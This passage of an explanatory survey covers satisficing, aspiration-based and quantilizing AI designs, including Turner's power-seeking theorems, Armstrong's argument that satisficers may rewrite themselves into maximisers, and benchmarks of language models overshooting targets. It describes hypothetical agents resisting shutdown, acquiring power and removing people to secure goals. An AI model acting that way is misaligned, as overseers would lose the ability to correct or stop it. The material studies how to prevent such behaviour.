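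Shah and colleagues also varied the quality of the training data by removing the best or worst 10% to 40% of the demonstrations. On cartpole, both the online variant and T-REX still beat the best remaining demonstration as quality fell. On lunar lander, hopper and walker, MinSubFI tended to have the higher return when the demonstrations were poor. T-REX did exceptionally well on half-cheetah. The test measured only return, so it doesn't show whether poor demonstrations also affect acceptability.

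### Policies that end an attempt early

One possible reason for the mismatch is that cost features are never negative and add up over time, so an attempt that ends sooner has fewer steps in which to build up cost. In Shah and colleagues' example, a failed attempt with a total cost of 30 dominates a successful demonstration with a total of 40. With a slope of 0.1, the failure has a subdominance of 0, while a slower success with a total of 60 has a subdominance of 0.1 × 20 + 1 = 3. Training would therefore teach the policy to fail quickly. Shah and colleagues encountered this problem in experiments when the features did not match the task's goal and training started from a random policy.

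Their remedy, padding, adds a fixed cost for each step by which an attempt is shorter than $h$, a number of steps that should be enough to finish the task. With $h=5$ and a padding cost of 10, the failure no longer dominates the demonstration, but its total cost of 50 is still lower than that of the slow success. The padding cost has to exceed 15 for the failure to cost more than the slow success.

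A high padding cost can make a fast success score worse than the demonstration, because the rule as stated also pads short successes. For example, an attempt that succeeds after two other states totals 20, but a padding cost of 16 raises its total to 52, which is worse than the demonstration's 40. To avoid this, the designer would need a way to recognise successful attempts and exempt them.

Shah and colleagues used padding only when training began from a random policy. The runs in both tables began from the offline policy, so attempts that ended early could have raised some of the acceptability scores. Shah and colleagues don't report how long the attempts lasted, so what follows is an inference from the scores.

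The hopper and walker results fit this explanation well. When the robot falls, the attempt ends, which lowers its return but also stops its costs from growing. GAIL on hopper and behavioural cloning on walker both had very high acceptability and below-average returns. In the standard version of half-cheetah, by contrast, every attempt runs for its full length, and GAIL's high acceptability there came with one of the best returns. The lunar lander crashes also fit, since a craft that drops straight to the ground has little time to accumulate cost.

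However, ending early is not enough to get a high score. The return on cartpole is the number of steps the pole stays up, and AIRL's pole fell after about 15 steps, but its acceptability was only 0.09. A short, violent fall can add up to a higher total than a long attempt in which the pole barely moves. MinSubFI's policies scored above 2 on the same task while keeping the pole up for almost all 200 steps. T-REX's result on walker is harder to explain. Its return of 20 suggests that the robot fell almost immediately, which should have kept its totals low, yet it dominated none of the demonstrations. Early endings therefore probably explain only part of the gap between the tables. Publishing the attempt lengths, or repeating the comparison with padded totals, would help to show how much.

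### Human players

Shah and colleagues also trained each method on the human players' lunar landings. People have different styles and make irregular mistakes, so their demonstrations are harder to learn from than a program's. This was the only test in which the demonstrators could have had aspiration levels.

| Method | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 173 |
| MinSubFI, online | 193 |
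| MinSubFI, fixed snippets | 6 |
| MinSubFI, offline | −25 |
| Behavioural cloning | −75 |
| MinSubFI, chosen snippets | −76 |
| AIRL | −197 |
| GAIL | −254 |
| T-REX, given features | −310 |
| MinSubFI, learned features | −487 |
| T-REX | −569 |

Only the online variant beat the players' average, and its lead of 20 points was small compared with the standard deviation of 118 among their landings. It scored far above every baseline. Practice in the simulator clearly helped, since the online variant started from an offline policy and the offline variant scored −25. The other four MinSubFI variants all did much worse than the players, including the two snippet variants, which Shah and colleagues designed to find the good parts of uneven demonstrations.

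The paper gives no acceptability scores for this test, and nobody asked the players whether they would have accepted the imitator's landings, so the evidence for the satisficing part of the theory is weak. The human test shows that subdominance can train a good pilot from uneven data, but this would be true whether or not the players were satisficing. Shah and colleagues suggest future experiments in which acceptability is subjective and changes over time. In a simple version, each player could set a standard before flying, then accept or reject landings without knowing who flew them.

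### Related methods and follow-ups

An earlier paper, *Minimally Subdominant Decision Transformer* (Shah and Ziebart, 2024), used subdominance with a different kind of learner, the decision transformer. This model learns from recorded attempts at a task, and it predicts the next action from what has happened so far and a target return. Shah and Ziebart replaced the true rewards with zero at every step except the last, where the reward was the negative of the subdominance. They trained the model entirely offline on standard recordings of the three robots. Scores are percentages of an expert's return, averaged over the robots for each type of recording.

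| Recordings | Subdominance, given features | Subdominance, learned features | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | 102.8 | 102.0 | 100.9 |
| Medium | 56.2 | 57.2 | 61.4 |
| Medium-replay | 36.6 | 35.0 | 62.0 |

Subdominance did about as well as the true reward when the data included expert attempts, even though it never saw that reward. It did much worse on the medium-replay recordings, which mix attempts from different stages of a policy's training, although it is meant to cope with uneven demonstrations. Shah and Ziebart report an average within half a percentage point of the ordinary decision transformer, but their own table gives 65.2 against 74.7 over all nine datasets. Without medium-replay, the gap is still at least 1.5 points. These experiments used offline training, so practice in a simulator might still close the gap, as it appears to have done with the human landings.

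As of October 2026, independent researchers do not appear to have replicated the MinSubFI results. The closest follow-ups come from a group at the University of Illinois Chicago that overlaps with the original team, and they have a different goal and don't retest the method. To learn several distinct styles, Farajzadeh and colleagues compare the distribution of rewards that the imitator earns with the distribution that the demonstrations earn, under a range of possible reward functions.

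The group has since applied a similar idea to rankings from several users. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, start with an existing policy and try to improve it for every user at once. Their method moves probability from one output to another only if no user ranks the second lower. Suppose one user ranks three routes A, B, C from best to worst, and another ranks them B, A, C. The method can move probability from C to A or B, but not between A and B.

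The test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal. Two simulated users both preferred short routes, but only one wanted to avoid certain regions. The new method improved the reward by 0.62 standard deviations for one user and 0.44 for the other. A rival method based on self-play improved it by 1.80 for the first user but lowered it by 0.22 for the second. The rival also had the higher combined reward, 1.77 against 1.09, so protecting the second user meant accepting a lower combined reward. The method succeeds if it does better than the starting policy for each user, but a user could still find the improved routes unacceptable.

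## Threshold agents and aspiration-based designs

An imitator trained to be acceptable gains nothing by doing better once it meets its standard. This resembles an older idea in AI safety, that of giving a powerful agent a goal it can finish. An agent told to make nine paperclips should be less dangerous than one told to make as many as possible, but a finishable goal does not by itself limit an agent's behaviour. Some of the arguments against the idea apply to any agent with a threshold.

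### Any acceptable plan will do

The simplest objection has three premises.

1. The agent accepts any plan that it expects to reach the target.
2. Many plans reach the target, and some of them cause harm that the target doesn't measure.
3. Nothing else in the agent's design ranks one acceptable plan above another.

If all three are true, the agent may choose a harmful plan. An agent that needs nine paperclips could order a box of ten, but it would also reach its target by taking over the shop or building a factory that never stops.

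The third premise is the one a designer can change, by adding a rule for choosing between acceptable plans. The easiest rule is to pick at random, but its safety depends on how high the target is. Suppose that, of 1,000 possible plans, only the ten with the highest scores are harmful, because they exploit a flaw in how the agent measures success. If 500 plans reach the target, a random choice is harmful 2% of the time. If only 20 plans reach a higher target, a random choice is harmful 50% of the time.

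### Meeting the target by building a maximiser

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose target is an expected utility of 9. It can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. It doesn't need to make more or keep counting the ones it has. But Armstrong argued that an agent able to rewrite itself could easily reach this target by turning itself into a maximiser.

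1. Any plan whose expected utility reaches the target is acceptable.
2. A maximiser achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same abilities, because it always takes the decision with the highest expected utility.
3. So if the satisficer has a plan that reaches the target, creating a maximiser to carry out the plan reaches it too.
4. For an agent that can improve itself, creating the maximiser is simpler than carrying out a complicated plan.
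5. The agent takes the simplest acceptable plan.

Armstrong mentions an exception to the second step, where other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers. The fourth and fifth steps are more doubtful. If the agent can order ten paperclips with one click, rewriting itself is not simpler, so the argument is stronger for hard targets than for easy ones. The fifth step also depends on the agent choosing the simplest plan, which the definition of satisficing doesn't require.

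A commenter asked why a satisficer that already expects to reach its target would change itself. Another, BruceyB, replied with a case in which a satisficer would have to. Sally has a target of nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. As a satisficer, she will accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser, she would refuse them and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she can reach her target only by rewriting herself.

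Sally's problem arises because she judges each move separately. If she chose a whole strategy in advance, she could commit to refusing the nine paperclips without changing how she makes other decisions. Armstrong responded that such an agent would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. But in this example, Sally's target of 9 is also the best possible expectation, so she can reach it only by doing as well as possible. With a target of 8.5, she could stay as she is. Her case is closely related to that of the bandit agent studied by Shinriki and colleagues, which never settles when its satisfaction level is too high.

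A satisficer could also build a separate maximiser without changing itself. One commenter considered this the more realistic danger, because the maximiser may continue after the satisficer has what it needs. A ban on self-modification would not prevent this, so the designer would also have to forbid building or hiring maximisers. Armstrong agreed that such a rule would be very tricky to write.

### Caps and ceilings

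Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of the target. Armstrong's agent requires the *expected* number of paperclips to be at least nine. It would accept a $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips, since the expected number is ten. A commenter suggested capping the utility instead, so that the agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[\min(U,9)]$, where $U$ is the number of paperclips. This agent would reject the gamble, because its expected capped utility is only $9 \times 10^{-100}$.

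The objection to this version is that the agent is still a maximiser. Another commenter made the same point about an agent that wants $U$ to exceed a threshold, since such an agent maximises its chance of success. It has no use for paperclips beyond the threshold, but it can always try to become more certain that it has made enough. An agent that is 99.9% sure can count again, install cameras, or remove people who might take a paperclip. Armstrong's definition avoids this obsessive counting.

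In 2017, Armstrong proposed a doubly bounded satisficer, which has a ceiling as well as a floor. A commenter on his 2011 post also suggested a range, with an expected number of paperclips between 8 and 11. Creating a paperclip maximiser would usually push the expected number far above 11, so an agent with this range would have a reason not to create one.

| Rule | 90% chance of ten paperclips | $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips | Creating a paperclip maximiser |
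|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number at least 9 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Maximise the expected number, counting at most 9 | Scores 8.1, so looks for something surer | Rejects | Accepts if no other plan is more likely to produce nine |
| Expected number between 8 and 11 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects if the expected number would exceed 11 |

The ceiling addresses the specific argument about paperclip maximisers, but it limits only paperclips. The agent could still create a postage-stamp maximiser that also made ten paperclips. The ceiling also applies only to an average, so it allows outcomes far above 11 if they are sufficiently unlikely.

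Whether to call these agents maximisers is partly a matter of words, as Armstrong and the commenter who suggested the range eventually agreed. In practice, an agent with a cap can still gain after reaching its target by becoming more certain that it has reached it, while an agent with a floor or a range on the expectation gains nothing more. The designer then has to decide how that second agent chooses among the plans that remain.

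### Keeping options open

The most general objection is that satisficers may still preserve themselves and acquire resources. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proved that in a range of situations most reward functions have an optimal policy that stays active and keeps its options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to many agents that don't optimise, including some satisficers. "Power" here means the ability to reach many different outcomes.

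Their argument is mainly about counting. Suppose an agent can shut down now, or keep running and fetch either an apple or a cherry. (Their example is the video game Pac-Man, where a ghost can kill the player.) Suppose also that the three outcomes are given the values 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order. A maximiser takes the best outcome. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random from the outcomes worth at least 3. The last column shows an additional rule, under which the agent shuts down whenever shutting down is good enough.

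| Value of shutdown, apple, cherry | Maximiser shuts down | Random satisficer shuts down | Satisficer that prefers shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0, 10, 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 33% | 33% | 67% |

Averaged over every way of assigning the values to the outcomes, the random satisficer shuts down exactly as often as the maximiser. Both rules choose using only the values, so each outcome is chosen equally often across those assignments. Shutdown is one of three outcomes, so it is chosen a third of the time. If there were 99 outcomes that required the agent to keep running, shutdown would be chosen 1% of the time, whatever the threshold.

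The theorem compares how many of these reorderings favour each group of outcomes. If the larger group contains $n$ copies of the smaller one, at least $n$ times as many reorderings favour the larger group as favour the smaller. In the example, $n$ is 2. For the random satisficer, two reorderings favour staying active, none favours shutdown and four are ties, so the theorem holds. (A caption in the paper says that two-thirds of the reorderings strictly favour the larger group for every rule shown, but for the satisficer the correct share is one-third.)

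The objection to threshold agents can then be stated with its conditions.

1. The agent's choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options.
2. More outcomes require staying active than shutting down, in the sense that swapping outcomes turns the smaller group into several copies within the larger one.
3. These swaps turn available options into other available options.
4. So for most reorderings of any goal, the agent is at least as likely to stay active as to shut down.

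The third condition can fail when results are uncertain. Suppose shutdown is certain to work, but trying to fetch an apple succeeds only 90% of the time and otherwise leads to shutdown. Swapping the apple and shutdown would turn certain shutdown into a certain apple, which no available action can guarantee. The theorem then doesn't apply as stated, although the agent may well still tend to stay active.

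The first condition rules out more designs. Turner and Tadepalli define satisficing as choosing uniformly at random from all options whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold. This definition covers Simon's rule of taking the first adequate option if the agent examines the options in a random order, because the result is then the same. It doesn't cover a search that always starts with shutdown. The last column of the table shows such a rule, under which the agent shuts down whenever shutdown is acceptable.

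The same distinction applies to quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of a trusted base distribution. The proof covers only a uniform base, in which every option starts with the same probability. Suppose instead that the base is human behaviour, and that people would choose shutdown 90% of the time and each of the two fruits 5% of the time. Suppose also that the quantilizer keeps the top half. In the least favourable case, where shutdown has the lowest value, the fruits take up 10 percentage points of that half and shutdown takes up the other 40, so the agent still shuts down 80% of the time.

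The theorem also counts goals rather than estimating which ones designers will choose. Someone who deliberately gives shutdown a high value isn't picking one of the six rows at random. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that anyone will build an unaligned, power-seeking agent. They list agents aligned with human interests and agents that can't be retargeted as cases where the results are not concerning or don't apply.

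An agent may also be too weak for the result to matter. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a learning method called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere can't make it leave. A stronger method, Go-Explore, can reach many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to redirect, and so more likely to produce power-seeking.

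This result seriously weakens the hope that random satisficing will prevent an agent from resisting shutdown. But the last column also shows that a satisficer can choose shutdown whenever shutdown is good enough, whereas a maximiser can choose it only when no other option is better. The benefit of a threshold comes from using this extra freedom for something other than the goal itself.

### Passing a target from step to step

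Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, designed a planning algorithm around this freedom. The user chooses several measures and specifies a set of acceptable expected totals, the aspiration set. For example, someone who wants ten pieces of fruit for at most a euro each could specify

$$\{(o,a,c): o,a\ge 0,\; o+a=10,\; c\le 10\},$$

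where $o$ is the number of oranges, $a$ is the number of apples and $c$ is the cost in euros. The agent doesn't try to get more fruit or to pay as little as possible.

An agent with several targets can accept plans that an agent with one combined target would reject. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one reply claimed that an agent with two targets could be treated as an agent with one. The combined rule subtracts each target from its measure, takes the lower result, and requires the expected value of that result to be positive. This is stricter than meeting both targets in expectation. Suppose the targets are seven paperclips and seven stamps, and a coin toss gives either twelve paperclips and four stamps or four paperclips and twelve stamps. The expected number of each is eight, so the plan meets both targets in expectation. But the lower result is always minus three, so the combined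 rule rejects the plan.

The algorithm works in a finite environment whose probabilities the agent knows and in which no state ever recurs. It alternates between two tasks. Before acting, the agent assigns a target set $\mathcal E_a$ to each action it might take, and chooses probabilities $p(a)$ such that

$$\sum_a p(a)\,\mathcal E_a\subseteq\mathcal E,$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the current target set. After acting, it has to assign a target set $\mathcal E_{s'}$ to each possible next state $s'$. If $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching that state and $f(s,a,s')$ is what the step adds to the measures, the condition is

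$$\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\big(f(s,a,s')+\mathcal E_{s'}\big)\subseteq\mathcal E_a.$$

The sums combine the sets point by point. Every target must also be achievable from the agent's current state. If these conditions hold at each step, the expected total over the whole task is inside the original set.

Suppose a robot has two hours to pick apples and its target is an expected total between 9 and 11. In the first hour it can pick 4 apples from nearby trees, or go to a distant orchard, where it picks 6 or 14 with equal probability. In the second hour it can rest or pick exactly 6 more. The expected total can therefore range from 4 to 10 if the robot starts nearby, and from 10 to 16 if it starts at the orchard.

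Suppose the robot prefers to stay nearby. The range 9 to 11 doesn't fit within 4 to 10, so the algorithm shifts it down by 1, to 8 to 10. It then needs another action to balance this, so it uses the orchard and shifts that range up by 1, to 10 to 12. If the robot picks each action with probability one half, the combined range is 9 to 11, as required.

In the second hour the robot does the following.

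- If it stayed nearby, it has 4 apples and needs an expected 4 to 6 more, so it picks again with a probability of at least two-thirds.
- If it went to the orchard, it has an average of 10 and needs an expected 0 to 2 more, so it picks again with a probability of at most one-third.

If the robot always picks again after staying nearby and always rests after the orchard, it averages exactly 10 apples. But half the time it is at the orchard and comes back with 6 or 14 apples, both outside the range. The guarantee covers only the expected total, so even a narrow target set can allow outcomes well outside it.

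The algorithm also doesn't try to correct for luck here. Its rule for passing on targets gives the robot the same new target after a poor harvest as after a good one, because the same second-hour options are available. The two conditions alone would allow the robot to aim for 4 more apples after a poor harvest and none after a good one. Dima and colleagues suggest also considering the variance of the total when choosing actions, which would favour less erratic behaviour.

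Narrowing a target early gives the robot more choice now and less later. If the robot cuts the range's width from two to one, the target for the nearby trees becomes 9 to 10. That target lies inside the original range, so the robot can stay nearby with certainty.

With more measures, the achievable totals can form complicated shapes. For $d$ measures, the algorithm therefore uses $d+1$ reference policies and works inside the simpler shape that their expected totals enclose. With apples and pears, three policies might give (0, 0), (12, 0) and (0, 12), which enclose a triangle. A target of 3 apples and 6 pears is a mixture of 25% of the first policy, 25% of the second and 50% of the third. Choosing again at every step leaves room for more moderate behaviour than picking one of these three extreme policies at the start and following it to the end.

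At each step, the algorithm considers one action chosen freely from those available and $d+1$ others that can pull the expected totals back towards the target. It then makes the free action as likely as the target allows. The agent uses the safety criteria to choose these actions. One criterion, which Dima and colleagues call disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. If the result of every action is certain, this is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could still bring about. An agent that avoids a high disordering potential therefore gives up the kind of flexibility that Turner and Tadepalli call power. Their theorem no longer applies to this agent, because its choices depend on more than the expected utilities.

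Another criterion is the KL divergence from a default policy, which could come from observing people. An imitator could therefore serve as the default policy, while the target set specifies the task. Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these criteria directly, because that would give the agent a new objective to optimise too hard. They suggest instead that the agent be less likely to choose actions with worse safety scores. For example, if one action leaves four possible futures and another leaves one, their disordering potentials are about 1.39 and 0. With a weight of 1 on this criterion, the agent picks the first action 20% of the time and the second 80%.

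An agent with one measure starts out as a satisficer if its target set runs from some minimum up to the highest achievable value. As the set shrinks and shifts, it can stop including the highest value still achievable, which gives the agent an upper limit as well as a lower one. However, with a single measure, the reference policies are the ones that maximise and minimise it, so the planner still has to work out how to maximise, even if the agent doesn't do so. Errors in the model of the environment can also break the guarantee.

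The published experiments concern computing effort, not safety. In random environments, the number of attempts needed to find suitable reference policies appeared to grow in proportion to the number of measures, but Dima and colleagues could not prove an upper limit on it. They also report preliminary evidence that an agent can learn the required policies when there is only one measure. As of October 2026, no direct follow-up study appears to have tested whether the safety criteria make an agent's behaviour less harmful.

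Other work on targets uses maximisation. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) covers homeostasis, in which an agent tries to keep its internal state near an ideal point, as an animal does by eating when hungry. Its formula minimises the *expected distance* from the target, whereas Dima and colleagues only constrain the *expected total*. With a target of 10 apples, a homeostatic robot would stay nearby and pick again, getting exactly 10 every time. It would never go to the orchard, since a harvest of 6 or 14 would leave it at least 2 away from the target whatever it did next. The homeostatic robot is more reliable than the aspiration-based one, but it is again a maximiser with a reason to remove every remaining uncertainty.

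### Do language models stop at a target?

A user can give a language model an explicit threshold by stating it, without building it into the model. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested how well Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini keep to such targets. They ran each model ten times on each benchmark, with 100 steps per run. In the homeostasis benchmarks, the model had to keep one or two quantities near a target while random changes pushed them up or down. After each step, the model received the current state and a reward that fell if a quantity was too high or too low.

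Both models largely succeeded with one quantity, but with two they systematically pushed one far beyond its target, often after a period of doing well. In one run, GPT-4o mini began requesting more of the second quantity when that quantity was already about 300 above target. Its requests rose from 15 to 20 to 25, and reached 325 by step 99. The quantity ended 10,978 above target.

In another benchmark, the model divided ten units per step between two goals, each with diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved from a fairly even division to giving everything to one goal by step 11. By the end, one goal had received a total of 1,076 and the other 154. A hint to balance the goals improved performance considerably, but some runs still failed in the same way.

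Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the models may be defaulting to maximising a single goal. They also suggest that a model may increasingly copy the pattern of its own recent actions. The runs they describe seem to fit the second explanation better. An agent trying to get as much as possible would have little reason to raise its requests by five at a time. GPT-4o mini also kept correcting the first quantity, which ended only 3 away from its target. The shifts between the two goals were similarly regular, with one model moving from 5 and 5 to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, until it reached 0 and 10.

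*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, describes the same experiments but says models neglected the other quantity only sometimes. The published examples come from failed runs, and neither account reports overall scores, so the accounts don't show how often each failure occurs. Both models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Replacing a model's record of its past actions with a varied one could help separate the explanations. If the requests then stopped growing, the model had probably been repeating its earlier actions.

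Models can also stop too late or too early in ordinary technical work. In *SimulCost* (2026), models choose the settings for physics simulations, where finer settings take more computing time. Experts who examined the models' reasoning found that the models often chose settings far finer than the task required, and tended to be less efficient when the accuracy requirement was looser. They also found runs where a model stopped as soon as its results had converged, without looking for a solution that took less computing time, and missed other warning signs. Some choices looked habitual, as when Llama-3-70B chose 1.5 for one setting on all 134 questions, though the right value was usually 1.0. A model can therefore overshoot a target without trying to maximise anything, and a clearer threshold may not correct that.

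## Quantilizers

A satisficer that picks uniformly at random from the adequate plans gives a plan that hardly anyone would consider the same chance as an ordinary one. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which takes ordinary behaviour into account. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those people would take in the same situation, ranks the actions by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction of the distribution.

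MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work on quantilizers, gives the example of an AI system for curing cancer. The plan that scores highest on a proxy based on cancer rates might be one that gives more people some other fatal illness. People almost never choose such a plan, so a quantilizer probably won't either.

### The definition

Let $B(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution and $u(a)$ its expected score on the proxy. Let $G(a)$ be the total base probability of all actions that score higher than $a$, and $T(a)$ the total for all actions that score the same as $a$, including $a$ itself. For a fraction $q$ above 0 and up to 1, a $q$-quantilizer takes action $a$ with probability

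$$Q_q(a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{B(a)}{q} & \text{if } G(a)+T(a)\le q,\\[2mm] \dfrac{B(a)}{q}\cdot\dfrac{q-G(a)}{T(a)} & \text{if } G(a)<q<G(a)+T(a),\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } G(a)\ge q.\end{cases}$$

The middle line handles ties at the threshold as Turner and Tadepalli do, by dividing what remains of the top fraction among the tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) instead orders tied actions arbitrarily. The safety bound holds with both methods.

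Suppose a trading program chooses among five plans, and the designer knows how often human traders choose each one. The last three columns give the program's probability of choosing each plan for different values of $q$.

| Plan | Human traders | Expected profit ($1,000s) | q = 100% | q = 10% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread a false rumour and bet on the crash | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
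| Exploit a price gap between two exchanges | 4.9% | 12 | 4.9% | 49% | 0% |
| Buy shares in a growing company | 15% | 8 | 15% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Buy corporate bonds | 5% | 8 | 5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Buy an index fund | 75% | 5 | 75% | 0% | 0% |

With $q$ at 10%, the two most profitable plans take up 5 percentage points of the top fraction. The shares and the bonds tie for the other 5 points, and the shares get three-quarters of those points because traders choose shares three times as often as bonds.

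At $q=1$ the program imitates the traders. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser that chooses only among actions the traders sometimes take. It never takes an action with a base probability of zero, however high its score.

### The bound on hidden cost

The formula never makes an action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Now suppose each action also has a hidden cost $c(a)\ge 0$ that the proxy leaves out. Then

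$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c]=\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a B(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_B[c].$$

A 10% quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and a 1% quantilizer at most 100 times. The designer doesn't need to know what the hidden cost is or which actions incur it. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected the apples.

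If the false rumour does $200,000 of damage that the profit figures omit, human traders cause an average of $200 of damage, the 10% quantilizer $2,000 and the maximiser $200,000. After this damage is subtracted, the traders make about $5,800 and the quantilizer $8,900, while the maximiser loses $100,000.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful. Danger and power do tend to rise together, but not necessarily by the same amount. In this example, the quantilizer adds $1,800 of damage and about $4,800 of profit, mainly because a fairly common plan, exploiting the price gap, is much better than the usual one. Without such a plan, the objection would be much stronger. The post also objects that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for what it gains. For example, sampling from the base distribution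 takes about 100 draws on average to find one action in the top 1%.

A quantilizer also differs from a KL penalty because it caps each action's probability relative to the base, while a KL penalty penalises only the average departure from the base. *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* derives both rules from Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the action's score. Penalising the largest ratio between new and base probabilities gives a quantilizer. In the trading example, the 10% quantilizer has a KL divergence of about 1.6 from the traders. A KL penalty set to produce the same divergence gives the rumour a probability of about 32%, compared with 1% under the quantilizer, because under the penalty a very high score can outweigh a very low base probability.

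### How a quantilizer differs from a satisficer

A satisficer that draws plans from the base distribution until one reaches its target is a quantilizer. Its $q$ is the share of base behaviour that reaches the target, so a target of $8,000 gives a $q$ of 25% and a target of $50,000 gives 0.1%. With a fixed target, the agent gets an adequate score if one is available, but the bound on hidden cost weakens as the target becomes harder to reach. Fixing $q$ instead keeps the bound the same, but the score may be too low.

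A satisficer that may pick any adequate plan has no such bound. Four of the five plans reach $8,000, so a satisficer that chooses uniformly among them picks the rumour 25% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the 25% quantilizer. A satisficer that prefers the quickest adequate plan may pick the rumour every time.

Armstrong's argument that a satisficer might build a maximiser is also weaker against quantilizers because, as MIRI points out, maximising isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would hand a task over to a maximiser one time in a million, a 1% quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000. This limit is less reassuring if the true base probability is higher.

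### The sense in which the rule is optimal

Suppose a designer requires the expected hidden cost to be at most $1/q$ times the base cost, whatever the non-negative costs are. Taylor proved that the $q$-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of all strategies that meet this requirement.

1. If a strategy takes some action with a probability above $B(a)/q$, all of the hidden cost might lie on that action, and the strategy would then break the requirement. So the requirement caps every action at $B(a)/q$.
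2. Given these caps, the way to get the highest expected score is to give the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This is what a quantilizer does.

Carey restates the result as a guarantee on true performance, meaning the proxy score minus the hidden cost. If the expected hidden cost of the base distribution is at most $k$, a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least

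$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[u]-\frac{k}{q}.$$

For any other strategy, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good. A strategy that ever takes an action outside the base distribution has no guarantee, because that action could do unlimited harm without affecting the average harm under the base distribution.

Carey uses this to criticise systems that maximise a weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to demonstrations. Such systems tend to settle on a single action, and when actions vary continuously, each action has a base probability of zero.

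The guarantee also shows how to choose $q$. For the trading program, in thousands of dollars:

| Limit on the traders' hidden cost (k) | Best q | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 50.0 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 7.2 |
| 1.5 | 100% | 4.5 |

The looser the limit on the hidden cost, the more caution is needed, until imitation is the best choice. *When to use quantilization* argues that imitation is best for many proxies, and that quantilizing is better when some fairly common actions do substantially better than average. The post practically rules out maximisation, because the possible cost grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0. That holds when there are very many actions, but if there are only five and the top one has a base probability of 0.1%, a small enough hidden cost can still favour maximising.

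A quantilizer is optimal only in the worst case. A designer who knows something about which actions are harmful can do better, for example by removing the rumour from the list.

### Hidden benefits

The bound assumes that hidden costs are never negative, meaning that no action is better than its proxy score suggests. Suppose a proxy scores doctors by patients seen per hour. Nine doctors in ten take their time and catch illnesses that nobody asked about, a hidden benefit of 1 per visit. The fastest tenth miss things, a hidden cost of 9 per visit. The average hidden cost is zero, so the base distribution looks safe. But a 10% quantilizer always works like the fastest tenth and incurs a hidden cost of 9 per visit.

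Carey extends the guarantee to hidden benefits of at most $h$ per action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[u]-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}\,h.$$

With $k=0$, $h=1$ and $q=0.1$, the extra term is 9, which equals the loss in the doctors example. Whether quantilizing is the best choice depends on which hidden effects have a limit.

| Hidden effects of an action | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Benefits have a limit, harms don't | Quantilizing |
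| Harms have a limit, benefits don't | Maximising or exact imitation, whichever guarantees more |
| Neither has a limit | Exact imitation |

The second row follows from a worst-case argument. Suppose no action can do hidden harm of more than 20. In the worst case, every action the quantilizer might take does this much harm, while the actions it has dropped carry hidden benefits large enough to keep the base average acceptable. A maximiser can't lose more than 20 either, and it has a higher proxy score. As printed, Carey's theorem is that no strategy can guarantee more than *either* maximising or imitating. The proof shows only that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of the two, but this is enough for the conclusion in the table.

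When harms and benefits are both unlimited, any departure from the base distribution is risky. A strategy that differs from it must take some action more often and another less often. If the first action carries a huge harm and the second a matching benefit, the two could cancel out in the base distribution but leave a net harm under the strategy.

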